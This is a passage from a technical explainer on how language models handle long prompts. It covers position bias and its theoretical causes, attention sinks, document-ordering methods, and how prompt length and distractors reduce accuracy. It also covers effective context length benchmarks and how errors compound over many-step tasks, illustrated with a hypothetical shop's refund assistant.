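| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Average | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

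GPT-5.2's gap in English amounts to about ten questions out of 500. The gap is also the difference between the best and worst of five scores, so chance would produce some gap even in a model with no position bias. Still, most models did better with the document at the start or end than in the middle, so a slight U-shaped pattern probably remains.

In thinking mode, the curves of the two DeepSeek models were flatter still, and Li and colleagues describe such models as almost immune to position bias. They looked at 65 questions on which thinking had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 38% of them, the model without thinking had failed to sort out conflicting documents, and in 28% it had cited some documents but missed the most relevant one. They didn't test thinking mode in other model families. Thinking mode also makes each answer slower and more expensive.

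These results don't show how models handle long prompts, because 20 documents, even at 500 tokens each, would fill only 1% of a million-token window. The distractors were also random documents from the same dataset, whereas those used in 2023 resembled the question. Part of the improvement since GPT-3.5-Turbo may therefore come from the easier test.

#### Multiple-choice letters

Li and colleagues found much larger gaps on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They put the right answer at the same letter for every question, then compared accuracy across the four letters. Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly, had a gap of 15.3 points between its best and worst letters. Adding five worked examples widened the gap to 56.9 points, with accuracy highest when the right answer was A and lowest when it was B. Examples also widened the gap for Qwen3-30B, from 8.6 to 19.8 points, and for DeepSeek-V3.2,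 from 1.6 to 10.1, but not for GPT-5.2.

This bias may arise because some letters appear more often than others among the examples' answers, much like the majority-label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. Asking the small model to think step by step, without any examples, reduced its gap to 5.1 points. The bias differs from losing a fact in a long text, since the four options are short and right next to the question. The scores didn't form a U either, and models generally did best when the right answer came first.

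### Why early tokens have a head start

One explanation of the U-shape is based on the transformer's design. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) showed that the causal mask favours early tokens more with each layer. Every later token can draw on the first one. In the next layer, tokens draw on vectors that already contain information from the first token, so its influence compounds.

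Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated the effect of position exactly for an untrained model. Its weights are random, so queries and keys don't match in any systematic way, and each token spreads its attention about evenly over itself and the tokens before it. In a five-token prompt, the last token gives each of the five about 1/5 of its attention, so no position has an advantage after one layer.

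With two layers, the first token can reach the last one through any of the five. Token number k gave it a share of 1/k in the first layer, and the last token gives token k a share of 1/5 in the second. The first token's total influence on the last is therefore

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5}\right) \approx 0.46$$

The fifth token has only one route, through itself in both layers, which gives 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.04. Causal attention alone therefore gives more weight to the start and does not produce a U-shape.

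Residual connections produce the other arm of the U. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so part of each token's vector passes through unchanged. If the old vector and the attention output count equally, a quarter of the last token's vector passes through two layers unchanged.

| Token | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with residual connections |
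|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

For long prompts, the sums turn into integrals. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let ρ be its influence on the last token, where 1 is the average. With two layers, x can act through any position z between itself and the end, and z gives it a share proportional to 1/z. Each further layer repeats the integration, so for H layers without residual connections

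$$\rho_2(x) = \int_x^1 \frac{dz}{z} = \ln\frac{1}{x}, \qquad \rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, a token 1% of the way into the prompt has 4.6 times the average influence, and a token at the halfway point has 0.69 times the average. With three layers, the figures are 10.6 and 0.24.

Residual connections let a route skip the attention step in any layer. If α is the weight of attention in each layer, the full result is

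$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\rho_r(x)$$

The first term is a spike at the last token and represents the route that skips attention in every layer. In the sum, r is the number of layers in which a route uses attention, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose those layers.

Chowdhury tested this on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, measuring how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final vector. The theory's ranking of the positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured ranking. Switching off RoPE, a common positional encoding, made practically no difference. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and rotating a random vector only gives another random vector.

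The theory matches the 2023 experiments less closely than the shared U-shape suggests. The right arm of the theory's U is only one token wide, and the weakest position is just before the last token, as in the table. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the passages came before the question, so even the last passage didn't include the prompt's last token. According to the theory, that passage would have very little influence in an untrained model. Chowdhury found that training spreads the last token's advantage back over the final 10% to 15% of the prompt. Most of the benefit of placing a passage near the end must therefore come from training.

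Chowdhury also calls the middle of the prompt a factorial dead zone because of the factor 1/(H−1)!, which is about 4 × 10⁻²³ for H = 24 layers. The actual drop in influence is far smaller, because routes that use attention in only one layer give every position equal influence. In the untrained Qwen2, the strongest position had roughly 100 times the influence of the weakest.

### A theory fitted to trained models

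Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, use the same ingredients but take their strengths from trained models. For each layer t, they combine the residual path and attention in one matrix:

$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

Here A_t holds the attention shares, λ_t is the weight of attention in that layer, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the influence of every token on the last one. Chowdhury's model is the special case in which attention is spread evenly and λ is the same in every layer.

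Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, under the causal mask, each added layer moves influence towards the start of the prompt, while stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. One such encoding, ALiBi, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

They compared the predicted curves with the measured influence of input tokens in ten models, on up to three collections of text. They measured error as the average distance influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a share of the prompt's length. The error was 0.62 for a theory without residual connections, 0.60 with a fixed weight of one half, and 0.09 with the measured weights. The last is a very good fit, although most of the prompts were only 256 tokens long.

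Chowdhury objects that the theory is partly circular because it uses numbers from trained models to argue that the bias comes from the models' design. The objection has some force, especially for models with RoPE, where the attention matrices also reflect what the model has learned. For ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and still got errors as low as 0.02, but here too they took the λ weights from the trained model.

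Chowdhury dismisses attempts to fix the dip by adjusting positional encodings such as RoPE, but proves only that RoPE has no effect when queries and keys are random. In a trained model they are no longer random, so RoPE's rotation can give nearby tokens more weight.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports how much the vector at each position mattered at each layer. In four models, recent positions grew more important from layer to layer, while the slight advantage of the first positions faded. Scrambling the words barely changed this pattern, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of the text. These results seem to contradict both theories, but the importance of a position's vector isn't the same as the influence of the original word. By the late layers, much of what the early words contributed has already moved into the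 last vector, and the model makes its prediction from that vector alone. Early words can therefore strongly influence the answer even when their own positions no longer matter. The main experiment also used windows of just ten words, and with 50 words the dip in the middle became more pronounced.

### Attention sinks and the demands of training

Trained models also have attention sinks. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices, and in many heads the first few tokens receive most of the attention even when they mean very little. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available because every later token can attend to it.

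In *Lost in the Middle*, which shares its short title with the 2023 study, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) looked for a cause in what training requires. They trained GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on memory tests borrowed from psychology. Each prompt listed 64 random nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the other, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words.

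Models trained only on the first task recalled nearly everything and usually began at the start of the list. Those trained only on the second were better at recalling words closer to the end. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together showed a U-shaped curve. Llama 3.2 1B still recalled almost the whole list, but began from both ends. When the researchers disrupted the attention sinks, the preference for the start disappeared and recall of the whole list got worse, but recall of the last few words didn't change. The sinks evidently help with tasks that draw on the whole prompt.

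Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the lost-in-the-middle effect is an adaptation to training. In their view, training on text often requires recalling the most recent words and sometimes words from anywhere, and models allocate their attention accordingly. They found the same pattern when models had to fill in missing parts of a sequence, which is closer to ordinary training. But lists of nouns are very different from web pages, and the experiments don't establish that real training text requires these two kinds of recall in a similar mix.

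The researchers also trained two other designs on the whole-list task. A recurrent network, which processes its input strictly in order, showed a strong bias toward the start of the list. T5, whose encoder processes the whole input without a causal mask, showed no such bias. This is good evidence that processing input in one direction contributes to the advantage of early tokens.

### Is the dip inevitable?

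Chowdhury concludes that the effect is "a structural inevitability of deep autoregressive transformers", but says elsewhere in the paper that training might overcome it. The calculation supports only the weaker claim, because it describes a model whose attention ignores content, and training is meant to make attention depend on content.

In the attention formula, a token's content can far outweigh its position. Suppose that one token in a 2,048-token prompt has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0. Softmax gives that token e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 2,047), or about 91% of the attention, wherever it stands. In a million-token prompt, a score of 16 would be enough for about 90%. A model that has learned to produce such scores can look up a fact in the middle of the prompt despite its initial positional bias.

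In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models with the same basic design can respond differently to a fact's position in the prompt. In the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights, accuracy followed a U-shape, highest when the fact was near the start or end, but the 7-billion version did better only near the end. Further training on instructions and human feedback cut the gap between the best and worst positions from 20 points to 10 in the 13-billion model but changed little in the largest. For MPT-30B, instruction training reduced the gap from nearly 10 points to around 4.

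The causal mask isn't necessary for a dip either. Flan-UL2 has an encoder without one, and its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when prompts were no longer than those in its training. On longer prompts, its accuracy followed a U-shape, so unfamiliar length alone can apparently cause the dip.

Chowdhury's best evidence for a lasting effect is that the ratio between the strongest and weakest positions was about 100 in the untrained Qwen2 and about 1,000 in the fully trained version. In a separate run, the valley grew relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps. Chowdhury attributes this to weaker training signals from tokens in the middle, which make the model slower to learn to use them. This argument is incomplete because the same weight matrices process every position, so what a model learns from facts near the ends of its training texts may also help it find facts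 in the middle.

The comparison also used a model with only half a billion weights, and Li and colleagues found the largest gaps in the smallest model they tested. More importantly, the comparison measured influence rather than accuracy. Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. Text at some positions could have much less influence on average, and the model could still find a particular fact there when a question calls for it.

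Most plausibly, the design of every such model biases it toward certain positions in the prompt before training, and training then determines how much this bias affects the answers. When a large model does simple look-ups, very little of the effect may remain.

### Putting the best document where the model looks

If a model attends more to some positions, a system can move the most relevant material there. Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, called AttnRank, in *Attention Basin*. They first measured how much the question's tokens attended to each document in a prompt. The documents at the start and end received the most attention, a pattern the researchers call the attention basin.

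The basin disappeared when Yi and colleagues removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together. Position alone doesn't easily explain this, since the text still had a beginning, a middle and an end. The models seem to detect a list of separate items and give more weight to those at its start and end. In Chowdhury's trained Qwen2, influence likewise rose sharply at the boundaries between documents.

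Once per model, AttnRank runs about 400 sample prompts and averages the attention that each position receives in the first layer, where position has the most effect compared with content. For each new question, it then puts the document with the highest search score in the position that gets the most attention, the second-best document in the position that gets the second most, and so on. If the shop retrieves five policy passages and its model attends most to the fifth position and then to the first, AttnRank would put the passage on gift cards last and the next most relevant one first.

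The table compares AttnRank with simpler orders. The questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require facts from several documents, and the scores are averages over ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. In MultiWOZ, a model has to track what a customer wants and is given similar conversations as examples.

| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% | 45.62% |
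| Most relevant first | 42.63% | 32.85% | 46.36% |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85% | 32.10% | 46.79% |
| Most relevant last | 43.55% | 34.50% | 46.92% |
| AttnRank | 44.72% | 34.72% | 47.20% |

AttnRank improves on random order, but only slightly. The much simpler rule of putting the most relevant item last achieved just under half of that improvement on HotpotQA and more than four fifths on the other two tests. Putting the most relevant items at both ends, as the U-shaped curve suggests, did worse than random order on 2WikiMultiHopQA. No order was best for every model. InternLM3 8B did better on both sets of questions with the most relevant document first than with AttnRank.

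AttnRank also needs the model's attention values, which the user of a closed model normally can't see. It relies on search scores to identify the right document, so if the search ranks the gift-card rule fourth out of five, AttnRank will put it in one of the positions the model attends to least.

#### Sorting by the model's own attention

An older method, attention sorting, does not use search scores. The model starts to answer, and the system records how much attention each document receives. The system then moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, typically for five rounds. This is slow, and position bias distorts the measurements, since a document may get little attention only because it is poorly placed in the prompt.

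Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether one round of attention sorting would be enough after correcting for position bias. An automated research system did most of the work. It estimated the usual attention at each position from the documents that received little attention, then adjusted every document's score accordingly. The prompts had about 28,000 tokens, with one relevant document among roughly 166.

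| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round, corrected | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For the first model, a single uncorrected round already moved the relevant document almost to the end, so the correction brought no improvement. For the second, which strongly favours text near the end of the prompt, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five. That figure may be too high, because Tang and colleagues chose the settings on the same questions they used for the final scores. Both models are old. But the result suggests that a single estimate of position bias can't recover everything the model misses. After each round, the relevant document may be in a better position, so the model has another chance to identify it.

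Sorting works only for material that can go in any order. The shop can rearrange retrieved passages, but it can't put a customer's third message before the first or separate a policy's exceptions from the rule they modify. It can still repeat the gift-card rule just before the customer's latest message. In Veseli and colleagues' tests, as the window filled up, models continued to use text well only when it was at the end.

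## Does a longer prompt hurt even when the model can find the fact?

Repeating the gift-card rule just before the customer's latest message puts it in the best position but doesn't shorten the prompt. Whether the length hurts accuracy depends mainly on the task and on what the extra text contains. When small models only had to look up a fact, tens of thousands of tokens of harmless filler barely lowered their accuracy. On sums, exam questions and programming, long inputs lowered accuracy even when the model could recite everything it needed.

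Long prompts are hard to study because four things tend to increase together. A prompt with 50 order records is longer than one with five and contains more distractors. It may also require the model to combine more facts, with more text between them. An experiment has to change one of these and hold the others constant to show which one hurts performance.

### The same question with more padding

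Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, given that John's living room has a marble floor and that Ethan is in John's living room, the model must judge whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. They expanded each fact into a paragraph and padded the prompt from about 250 tokens to 3,000. Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%.

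The researchers varied the padding to separate the causes. To add length without distractors, they filled the prompt with copies of the two relevant paragraphs. Accuracy still fell, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant text. To test distance, they changed where the two paragraphs appeared, and most models did better when the paragraphs were adjacent than when they were scattered. Unexpectedly, distracting passages from books usually reduced accuracy more than paragraphs from other questions of the same type.

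### Reciting the evidence and still getting it wrong

A model that does worse with a longer prompt may simply have overlooked a fact it needed. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They split ordinary problems into evidence and a question, put irrelevant essays between the two, and separately asked the model to copy out both parts word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU exam problems perfectly, as many as with short prompts, but its accuracy at solving them was 24.2% lower.

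The essays could still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. One problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 equals x2 + 46, and asks for x3. The model answered 146 when given the short version. After 25,000 spaces, it wrote that x2 equals 100, then that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't know x2. With 30,000 spaces, the performance of both small models they tested fell by at least 7% on every task. Distance wasn't the whole cause, because the losses still reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B when the spaces came first and the evidence was right next to the question.

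In the strictest test, an attention mask hid the filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The hidden tokens still counted toward the position numbers.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
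| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The extra length hurt larger models much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Both still added the numbers perfectly.

The argument has a gap, because a model that can copy the evidence when told to may not look for it when told to solve a problem. Du and colleagues tested a remedy that this gap suggests. The model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only that evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of input, this raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained less on RULER, a standard long-context benchmark. Its score rose 4 points on the harder of two question sets at 32,000 tokens and did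 not rise on the easier one at 128,000.

The shop could use the same method by having its model copy out the gift-card rule and the payment record, then decide on the refund in a fresh request. Anything the model fails to copy will be missing from that second request. Small open models copied too unreliably on RULER, and the method made their results worse.

### Was the filler really harmless?

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking itself lowers accuracy. Models are trained on continuous text, which has no gaps of 30,000 positions between one visible word and the next. Liu hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, then asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time, compared with 48% to 54% when the same filler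 was masked.

Blank spaces also have an effect of their own. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with neutral text that brought the prompt to 4,096 tokens. It scored 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with spaces instead. A long run of spaces is apparently a very strange input for this model, so the losses that Du and colleagues measured with spaces and masks probably overstate how much length hurts.

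That doesn't account for their experiment with essays, which were visible, ordinary text and generally hurt performance more than spaces did. Liu's look-up task requires no reasoning, and Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) also reports that accuracy falls when irrelevant text is added, even though the evidence and difficulty stay the same. Liu accepts that length may hurt reasoning even if it hardly affects look-up.

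Tests of newer and larger models provide some evidence that it does. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave four models in thinking mode difficult mathematics problems, either alone, after long irrelevant text or as a subtask. In the last two settings, their scores were 9% to 15% lower than when the problems were given alone, and they wrote up to 74% less reasoning. The models could find the problem but seem to have put less work into solving it, which might also explain some of the earlier losses.

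#### Repeating a good example

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* found that longer prompts reduced accuracy even when the extra text was just more copies of one good example. The researchers paraphrased problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, to create 318 pairs that shared a solution method. Each test problem came with its partner as a worked example. With enough copies of that example, accuracy was lower than with either an irrelevant example or no example.

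The paper concludes that length alone is enough to cause this, but the models may also be solving the repeated problem instead of the new one, a mistake that each added copy makes more likely. Those answers would be marked wrong, because the researchers removed pairs that had the same final answer. Elsewhere in the paper, Ministral 3 8B made this mistake. Its score fell from 68.5% with one long worked example to 26.5% with three, while the share of its answers that matched an example's answer rose from 14.9% to 64.3%. The main models in the paper also have only about 8 billion weights, and larger ones may be less likely to confuse the two problems.

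### How attention gets diluted

The attention formula gives one reason why extra text might do harm: every added token takes a small share from the rest. If one relevant token has a score of s and n distractors each have a score of 0, the relevant token receives the share

$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

With s = 10, e^s is about 22,026, so the token's share of attention is 0.96 among 1,000 distractors, 0.69 among 10,000 and 0.18 among 100,000. With 100,000 distractors, most of the mixture that attention passes on comes from irrelevant text, even though the token's content and score haven't changed.

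Trained models can partly escape this because they learn the scores. Only the gap between scores matters, so a model can raise the score of the relevant token or lower those of the others. If it gives the 100,000 distractors a score of −5 instead of 0, they add only 100,000 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 674 to the sum, and the relevant token's share returns to 0.97. To keep the same share among a hundred times as many distractors, a model only needs to widen the gap by ln 100, or about 4.6.

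A model may not need the whole share, either. Liu measured the share in the eight attention heads that focused most on the evidence. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct answer stayed almost as probable as in a short prompt until the share fell to about 0.35, and then its probability dropped steeply. This may be why some models seem unaffected by a lot of added text and then fail quite suddenly.

Widening the gap in scores only partly helps, because a model with fixed weights can't widen it forever. For any fixed gap, a long enough prompt pushes the relevant token's share of attention towards zero. Real distractors also vary in score, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain some that score highly. A single distractor with a score of 10 takes as much attention as 22,026 distractors with a score of 0. In the example with 1,000 distractors, adding one distractor with a score of 10 lowers the relevant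 token's share from 0.96 to 0.49.

### Text that competes with the answer

Liu tested such rivals by surrounding the river's code with codes for other things. In prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 11% to 21%, compared with at least 96% with the same amount of neutral filler. The harm came mostly from sentences that gave the river a second code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models were right 97% to 100% of the time without such a sentence and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one. Codes for other things barely mattered at these lengths.

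The result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the question has no single right answer if a prompt gives two codes for the river and no reason to prefer either. Prompts of about 32,000 tokens gave the river an average of about 50 wrong codes, and even a careful person couldn't have picked out the intended one. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one conflict, so the experiment also can't show how well models handle long prompts containing text that resembles the fact but doesn't contradict it.

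Liu's measurements partly support the dilution argument. The attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance the models lost, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. But in prompts without a conflict, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10%. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so low attention may be an effect of the model's difficulty with the prompt as much as a cause.

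Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) used fairer distractors, which a careful reader could reject. Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, hid a sentence in which a writer says the best writing tip they got from a college classmate was to write every week. The four distractors gave a professor's tip, the classmate's worst tip, a tip from high school and one the writer no longer believed in. A single distractor still lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop in accuracy grew with the length of the prompt. Of the 18 models in the study, the Claude models were the most likely to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

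All 18 models found the hidden sentence more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences around it than when the surrounding text formed coherent essays. Chroma doesn't explain why. The effect may be related to the extra harm that Levy and colleagues saw from continuous passages of books, though neither study tested this.

Chroma also asked models 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did better with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens on average, than with the full history of about 113,000. Thinking mode helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't include the dates of a gardening workshop and of planting tomatoes, although it did. The full history is longer, adds distractors and makes the model search, so this comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. It does show how much the shop could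 gain from a search system that found only the right passages.

No real search is that good, so a short prompt might leave out something the model needs. *RepoReasoner* (2026) compared 10,000 and 30,000 tokens of retrieved code. The longer prompts slightly helped GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-235B and slightly hurt DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score fell from 40.4% to 37.8%.

### Effective context length

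Effective context length is the prompt length up to which a model stays above a stated accuracy on a stated task. The measure comes from the RULER benchmark (Hsieh et al., 2024). Until then, developers had mostly relied on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that this sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. RULER added several kinds of needle and other artificial tasks, and the effective lengths measured with it were far below the advertised context windows.

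A needle is also easier to find when the question repeats its words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this overlap. In one example, the hidden sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short prompts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The paper defines a model's effective length as the longest prompt at which it keeps at least 85% of its short-prompt score. For GPT-4o that threshold is 84.4%, so its effective length on this task was well under 32,000 tokens.

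*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, RULER's easier set of questions:

| Test | Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 71.4% |
| QA-1 | Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | – |
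| NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% | – |

Suppose the threshold is 85% of the score at 4,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, that is 73.4% on QA-1 and 31.2% on NoLiMa. Its effective length is then 32,000 tokens on QA-1 but 8,000 on NoLiMa, so neither figure means much without the name of the task. With an absolute threshold of 85%, its effective length would be 4,000 tokens on QA-1, and it would have none on NoLiMa.

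Dilution is a plausible explanation. When the question and the needle share a rare word, a head that matches words can give the needle a very high score. Without a shared word, the score is probably lower, which leaves the needle with a smaller share of attention. Among 1,000 distractors, that share is 0.96 when s = 10 but only 0.29 when s = 6. Changing how the model handles position can recover some of the lost accuracy. The 2026 paper's method, which adjusts the RoPE encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%.

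Customers often don't use the policy's words. A customer who writes "put it on my Mastercard" uses almost none of the words in a rule about refunds to the original payment method, so the effective length of the shop's model will probably be closer to the one for NoLiMa.

### When the answer needs many facts

A refund decision also depends on several facts at once. *Sequential-NIAH* (2025) varied the number of needles and found that every model's accuracy fell as the number grew. Many of its questions require the needles in chronological order, so the models had to sort the facts as well as find them.

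*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 already score at the ceiling on BABILong, a test that scatters the facts needed to answer a question through long irrelevant text. Anthropic's smaller Haiku scored 19.6% with the full text and 27.9% after the researchers cut the prompt to a quarter of its length by removing only distractors. Even a perfect search would therefore have left Haiku with a low score. The paper also warns that some earlier studies shortened prompts by cutting the middle, which removes evidence as well as filler and can make short prompts look worse than long ones.

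Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) argue in *LEAPS* that even tests with several needles leave out much of what long tasks require, because the answer is usually written somewhere in the prompt. Their benchmark has six state-tracking tasks, where the model must work out the current situation from a series of changes, and six pattern-learning tasks, where it must predict something from many past observations. For example, the model tracks balls under cups that repeatedly change places, or predicts a chess player's next move after reading their past games.

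They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 512,000 tokens of input. All the models were close to perfect at finding facts, but on three state-tracking tasks (the cups, piles of coins and a list of market orders) they often did no better than a simple baseline such as guessing, and sometimes did worse. The best open models found over 90% of facts at 128,000 tokens but did about as badly as the baselines on the new tasks. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, scores on the new tasks fell by up to 80%. Pattern learning sometimes improved with moderately longer prompts and then declined, even though more observations should make prediction easier.

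These drops reflect more than prompt length. A longer cup puzzle contains more swaps, and missing one can make the answer wrong. The models also couldn't write code, which would have made the puzzle trivial, and had only about 16,000 tokens for reasoning. One Qwen model was still following the cups one swap at a time when it ran out of tokens at swap 817. Allowing 32,000 tokens didn't raise scores further in the open models that Yen and colleagues tried, but even that is very little for a 128,000-token puzzle. They also tested the leading models on only 50 examples per task and didn't include the GPT-6 models.

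The shop could easily avoid some of these failures by letting its model use a calculator or run code, but the model would still have to recognise that it needs to keep a running account. If a customer exchanges one item, gets a partial refund on another and then cancels a third, no sentence in the prompt states how much the shop still owes. The model has to work that out from the whole sequence, and if it overlooks the partial refund, the total will be wrong even if it gets every rule in the policy right.

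## Why do errors mount over a task of many steps?

To keep a customer's balance correct, the shop's model has to get every update right. Even if its error rate is very low, the chance of at least one mistake grows over hundreds of updates. In experiments, the error rate also rose as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once the prompt contained mistakes of their own. In one family of models, thinking mode stopped earlier mistakes from causing more. Agents that can test and repair their work can complete much longer tasks than you would expect from their error rates.

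### From error rate to horizon length

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets two steps right with probability p × p and t steps right with probability p^t. Horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability falls below a threshold s, usually one half. To find it, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

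With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, H is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. A shop is unlikely to accept a 50% chance of success, so the table also gives the horizon for an 80% chance, rounded up to whole steps.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 |
| 99% | 69 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 224 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 2,232 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An extra percentage point of accuracy therefore lengthens the horizon far more when the model is already accurate. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

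Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. To double its horizon from 64 steps to 128, a model only has to raise its accuracy per step from 98.9% to 99.5%, which would barely show on such a test.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. If the risk grows during the task, the horizon is shorter. For example, if the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points at every step, the 50% horizon is 48 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%.

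Errors also aren't independent if some cases are harder than others. Suppose the model gets every step right on half of the shop's cases and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but 62% of its 69-step runs contain no error, more than the 50% the formula predicts, because the errors are concentrated in the hard cases.

Correcting errors can lengthen the horizon much more. If the model catches and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do harm, and makes no new ones, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1% to 0.1% and the horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

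### A running sum with nothing to plan

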